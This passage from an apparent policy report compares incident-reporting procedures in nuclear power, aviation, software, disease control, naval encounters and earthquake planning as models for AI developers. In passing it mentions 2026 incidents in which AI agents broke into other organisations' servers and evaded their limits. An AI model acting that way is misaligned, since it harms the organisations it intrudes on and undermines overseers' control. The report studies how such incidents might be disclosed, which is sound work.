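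This arrangement reduced what the regulator told the public. When INPO had already warned the industry about a problem, the NRC sometimes decided that its own notice would be a duplicate and didn't issue one. Over two years, it did this about 12 times and issued roughly 180 notices. GAO recommended that the NRC publish notices even when INPO had already issued a warning. Plants still had to file public reports of the underlying events, but those reports didn't show that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants.

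INPO is still the best example of competitors depending on an industry body without legal powers for their safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and that the chair of the NRC calls its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to Camacho, the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Better evidence comes from a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unplanned shutdowns. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so members save money by learning from one another.

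American utilities competed little with one another in 1979, though, because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories. A utility could admit a fault to its peers without losing customers to them, but an AI developer that did the same might lose some.

Some reactor startups resemble AI developers more closely, and they have been slower to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Camacho quotes a former NRC official as saying that newcomers question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits. One company, Oklo, hopes to join soon. Another, Aalo Atomics, says it is too early to commit because it doesn't yet know how the NRC will oversee small reactors. Many developers of new reactors have only designs so far, so they may become less reluctant once insurers start asking questions.

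### Aviation: public reports and anonymous ones

In the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agreed to hold inquiries into air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted detailed standards for these inquiries, known as Annex 13, in 1951. Neither step was a response to a particular crash. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may each send a representative. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. Cockpit recordings and witness statements have special protection from disclosure.

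Compliance is incomplete even in aviation. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained in recent years that only about half of accident investigations lead to a published final report. The country leading an investigation can also have a conflict of interest. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then led the investigation into its own forces' actions because the aircraft had crashed in Iran. Canada and Ukraine rejected its final report as inadequate. OpenAI was in a similar position when it ran the Hugging Face inquiry and decided which weeks the outside reviewers should examine.

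US aviation has a separate scheme for reporting near-misses, which grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of clearance. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral go-between in April 1976.

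NASA removes the names from the safety reports it receives, looks for hazards, alerts the people who can fix them and puts the anonymised reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests pilots trust the scheme, though the total doesn't measure how many near-misses go unreported.

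The United near-miss closely resembles OpenAI's in May 2026, which other developers are not known to have heard about. NASA's solution would be harder to apply to AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or direct aircraft in the United States, so the source of an anonymous report is hard to guess. It would be easier to guess among only about five frontier developers. Aircraft designs also change slowly, and regulators certify each one, so a warning stays useful for years, while a warning about an AI model may be out of date in months.

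An AI scheme could still borrow the practice of taking reports from individuals. If the scheme protects her job, an engineer has less reason than her employer to worry about how a report might affect the company's share price.

### Software: the finder sets the deadline

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and, by a common estimate, disabled about 6,000 computers on the internet. Administrators struggled to reach one another because many had cut their connections to stop the program. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Response teams from several countries formed an international forum in 1990.

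Setting up an organisation was much quicker than agreeing on rules. For years, researchers who found software flaws argued with the companies that made the software about when to publish them. The companies wanted flaws kept secret until they had a fix, and some took as long as they liked. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not a fix was ready. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, has given makers 90 days before publishing.

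The finder, not a regulator, enforces these deadlines by publishing the flaw, which makes coordinated disclosure the only procedure here that is largely self-enforcing. Project Zero has reported that makers repair well over 90% of the flaws before its deadline.

The custom covers those who find a flaw and the product's maker better than it covers anyone else. In 2017, researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that affected nearly every modern computer. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, before the flaws became public. The US government's response team learned of them from news reports in January 2018. Nobody had broken a rule, because no rule required anyone to notify the government.

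O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a procedure for AI based loosely on coordinated disclosure in software. Anyone who found that a model had a dangerous capability, such as advanced hacking, would tell a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences, aiming to give them as much time as possible before the public heard. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expect vague definitions to lead companies afraid of liability to swamp the coordinator with reports, and companies unsure of their legal protection to send none.

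The proposal deals with what a model can do, and deadlines are harder to apply to incidents. A software deadline works because someone other than the maker knows about the flaw. When Larch's agent enters Moor's server, Larch may be the only one who knows, and then no one else can threaten to publish. The custom would work where outsiders find the traces first, as the Nightingale Collective did on the German wiki. The Collective could have told OpenAI that it would publish after a fixed number of days, giving OpenAI time to notify the wiki's owner. Secrecy about a software flaw also ends naturally when the maker ships a repair, but developers often can't say when they have repaired an AI agent's tendency to evade its limits.

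### Disease outbreaks: a 24-hour rule under strain

Governments had been trying to revise the International Health Regulations since 1995, because the old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They made slow progress until SARS, a new respiratory disease that Chinese officials had played down, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The World Health Assembly adopted the new text in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007.

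The regulations now bind 196 parties. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it may amount to an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A published flow chart helps officials decide, using four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual or unexpected, may it spread internationally, and may it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

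Governments also learned from SARS not to rely on the affected country to report an outbreak first. WHO may act on unofficial reports, and when it asks a government about one, the government must send an initial reply within 24 hours. A similar right to ask would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, because no developer had a duty to say whether the intruder was its own.

WHO used this power on 1 January 2020, a day after a public notice from Wuhan described a cluster of pneumonia cases. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or within days, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. China may also have missed the deadline for its first notice, but that depends on when its officials finished assessing the outbreak, which only they know. New York's law on AI incidents gives developers similar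 latitude over when their deadline starts.

WHO has no penalty for a late reply, while an honest report can harm the country that makes it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The regulations call for restrictions no stricter than the risk requires, but governments ignored this and faced almost no consequences. Another health ministry might reasonably decide to wait for more data before reporting.

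Between 2017 and 2023, 19 countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region ran simulation exercises to test their plans and procedures, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. But ministers in an exercise don't have to decide whether to risk real losses in tourism.

AI incidents are easier to conceal than disease outbreaks. Outsiders eventually detect an outbreak because patients turn up in hospitals, travel abroad and infect people who see other doctors, but they have no similar way to learn about an AI agent that an engineer has switched off. In both fields, though, the party with the most information can lose a great deal by sharing it early.

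### Two navies that could see each other

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, passed dangerously close and occasionally collided. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Washington proposed talks in April 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. Repeated near-misses were enough to prompt the agreement, without an accident first starting a war.

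The agreement is short and public. Ships must keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies report problems through naval attachés and review them at annual meetings, which they have kept out of the news. By most accounts, serious incidents became less frequent in the 1970s. The meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, although the 1985 meeting was delayed by several months after a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany.

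The Soviet side had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the agreement worked without them. This is evidence against the argument that a shared procedure needs exact numbers. The navies could probably manage with vaguer rules because every encounter had at least two witnesses with cameras and logs. When officers met to discuss a complaint, both sides already knew roughly what had happened. A vague deadline for reporting an AI incident would let one party delay while the other didn't know an incident had happened.

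The agreement couldn't settle a dispute about where it applied. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The warships were passing through waters where the United States claimed a right of passage that the Soviet Union did not recognise.

Only two navies were involved, and neither was trying to sell anything or attract investors. Their officers also faced the same danger, since a collision could drown sailors on either ship. Warnings between the US and Chinese governments resemble this case more closely than warnings among AI companies do, but an AI agent in a power grid is much harder to see than a destroyer.

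### An earthquake that hasn't happened

Israeli and Jordanian emergency experts wrote joint procedures without waiting for a disaster, in a three-year project that ended in November 2012, according to the United Nations' *Israel, Jordan and Palestine*. For the part on using social media in an earthquake, Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media*, listed 30 topics it might cover and put them to 28 experts in two rounds. At least 75% of the experts had to agree on a topic for it to pass, and 26 topics passed. This is a practical way to begin drafting because it quickly shows which few points need negotiation. AI developers could use it for triggers and deadlines.

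A 2012 exercise showed that responders from both countries could work in mixed teams. *The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team with social media took an average of 27 minutes to reach a casualty, compared with 40 for the other team. Both teams were mixed, so the gap isn't evidence for joint procedures.

A later project added the Palestinians. According to DMAT's *PDEX-JIP* (2023), the three sides rehearsed new procedures in a tabletop exercise on 9 January 2023. The United Nations had launched the dialogue that led to these procedures nearly ten years earlier. CERIDES's *The Full Scale Exercise of DG-ECHO project PDEX* describes the full-scale exercise that followed, which took place simultaneously in Israel and Palestine, with Jordan taking part.

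*Regional Cross-border Disaster Collaboration* (Rinaldi, 2022) draws on interviews with twelve people who had worked on the project, in the region or on similar procedures elsewhere. They said that strong partnerships, a realistic exercise scenario and organisers whom all three sides accepted as neutral had helped. They also described difficulties, including agreeing on what information to exchange, keeping the procedure up to date and getting people to follow it. An AI procedure would probably face these difficulties too. The full-scale exercise was planned for March 2023, seven months before war broke out in Gaza, and no real earthquake is known to have tested the procedure.

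The governments have been discreet about their cooperation. JNS's *Natural disaster drill makes for seemingly unnatural Middle East cooperation* describes "quiet understandings" that they would help one another. This discretion may have made the cooperation possible, since their voters might have objected. The comparison with AI is weakest on motives for hiding an incident. Nobody causes an earthquake, so Jordan would have no reason to hide one and no court would have to decide who was at fault.

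### The six fields side by side

| Procedure | Parties | Trigger and time to agreement | Public | Closed | Who enforces it | Evidence that it was followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification treaty | 136 | Chernobyl; 5 months | The text | Details that a government gives in confidence | States, but they can opt out of arbitration | Doubtful in 2017 |
| INPO | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Three Mile Island; about 9 months | Little beyond its aims | Plant evaluations, ratings and warnings | Peers and insurers | Strong among utilities; few startups in a federal pilot have joined |
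| Annex 13 | Nearly every country | No single accident; 7 years after the Chicago Convention | The text and final reports | Cockpit recordings, witness statements | National authorities | About half of final reports appear |
| NASA reporting scheme | US pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | 1974 crash; 16 months | The rules and anonymised reports | Names | Nobody; reporters can avoid penalties | More than two million reports |
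| Software disclosure | Thousands of makers and finders | Morris worm; weeks for the first team, 12 years for CERT/CC's deadline | The policies, and flaws after the deadline | Flaws before the deadline | The finder, by publishing | Makers usually meet Project Zero's deadline |
| International Health Regulations | 196 | SARS; about 2 years | The text | Early reports to WHO | Nobody | Late reply in January 2020 |
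| Incidents at Sea | 2 | Collisions; 5 years | The text | Annual reviews | Each navy, by complaint or retaliation | Mostly, with a clash in 1988 |
| Earthquake procedure | 2, later 3 | None; a 3-year project | How the experts drafted it | Understandings between governments | Nobody | Only in exercises |

The rules are public in six of the eight rows. The exceptions are INPO and the earthquake procedure, which both depend on a small group whose members trust each other or prefer not to explain what they do. In the other six, people outside any such group may have to use the rules, such as a pilot, a health official in a distant province or a researcher who has found a software flaw. Moor and Services Australia were also outsiders who needed to know what to do.

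The second half of the pattern, that incident details stay confidential, holds only partly. Aviation investigators withhold the cockpit recording but publish their findings, and people who find software flaws disclose them once the maker has had time to fix them. In both fields, confidentiality has a purpose and a limit. INPO and the annual naval meetings have kept their discussions closed without any such limit, so outsiders know much less about how well they work. The aviation and software approach seems better suited to AI incidents, because the public has good reason to doubt developers' accounts of themselves, but someone must decide in advance when the secrecy ends.

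Almost all the procedures in the table have weak formal enforcement, which suggests that a procedure can be useful without a court behind it. Some rely on other kinds of pressure: finders can threaten to publish, insurers can press utilities to comply, and navies can retaliate. The nuclear treaty and the health regulations have nothing comparable, and they are also the two cases with the clearest doubts about whether a government told others what it knew.

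### Disasters that led to nothing

Five of the eight procedures came after a disaster, and a sixth came after a series of collisions. The table includes only cases in which somebody wrote a procedure, so it can't show whether a sufficiently bad incident would lead AI developers and governments to agree on one.

Nobody has counted how often disasters lead fields to agree on shared procedures, but an invented example shows how studying only the agreements can mislead. Suppose that a hundred fields could each use a shared procedure. Forty have had a disaster, and eight of those then agreed on a procedure. Of the sixty without a disaster, two agreed on one anyway. A historian who studied only the ten agreements would find that 80% of them followed a disaster. In this example, a disaster does make agreement more likely, but only 20% of the fields that had one reached an agreement, compared with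 about 3% of the others.

Some disasters did not lead to an international agreement. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plant that scientists suspected of another radioactive release sixty years later, and a British reactor caught fire at Windscale. No notification treaty followed either accident, and the Soviet government kept the explosion secret for about three decades. Three Mile Island led to the creation of INPO in the United States, but the only international result was a set of voluntary IAEA guidelines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Governments later spent years negotiating inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, but those talks collapsed in 2001.

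Secrecy may partly explain why Chernobyl led to an international agreement and the accidents at Mayak and Sverdlovsk did not. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden within days, whereas the Soviet authorities could deny or hide what had happened at the other two sites. A disaster probably can't push governments into an agreement unless they find out about it and can see who was responsible. It also helps to have a draft ready, as the IAEA did in 1986.

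People also tend to write rules for the disaster they have just had. The nuclear treaty covers releases that cross a border because Chernobyl's did. The health regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports because official reports of SARS had come late. A procedure written after the summer of 2026 would probably cover agents that break into other organisations' servers, but might not cover a very different incident.

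Comparisons within a field avoid some of these problems, because the technology and the regulator are roughly the same. In the nuclear industry, utilities that did not compete for customers all joined INPO after an accident frightened them. Startups that compete for investors, and have had no such accident, have mostly stayed out of INPO's supplier programme so far. The two groups differ in both rivalry and fear, so the comparison can't separate their effects. AI developers compete with each other as the startups do, and since July 2026 they have also felt some of the fear that the utilities felt.
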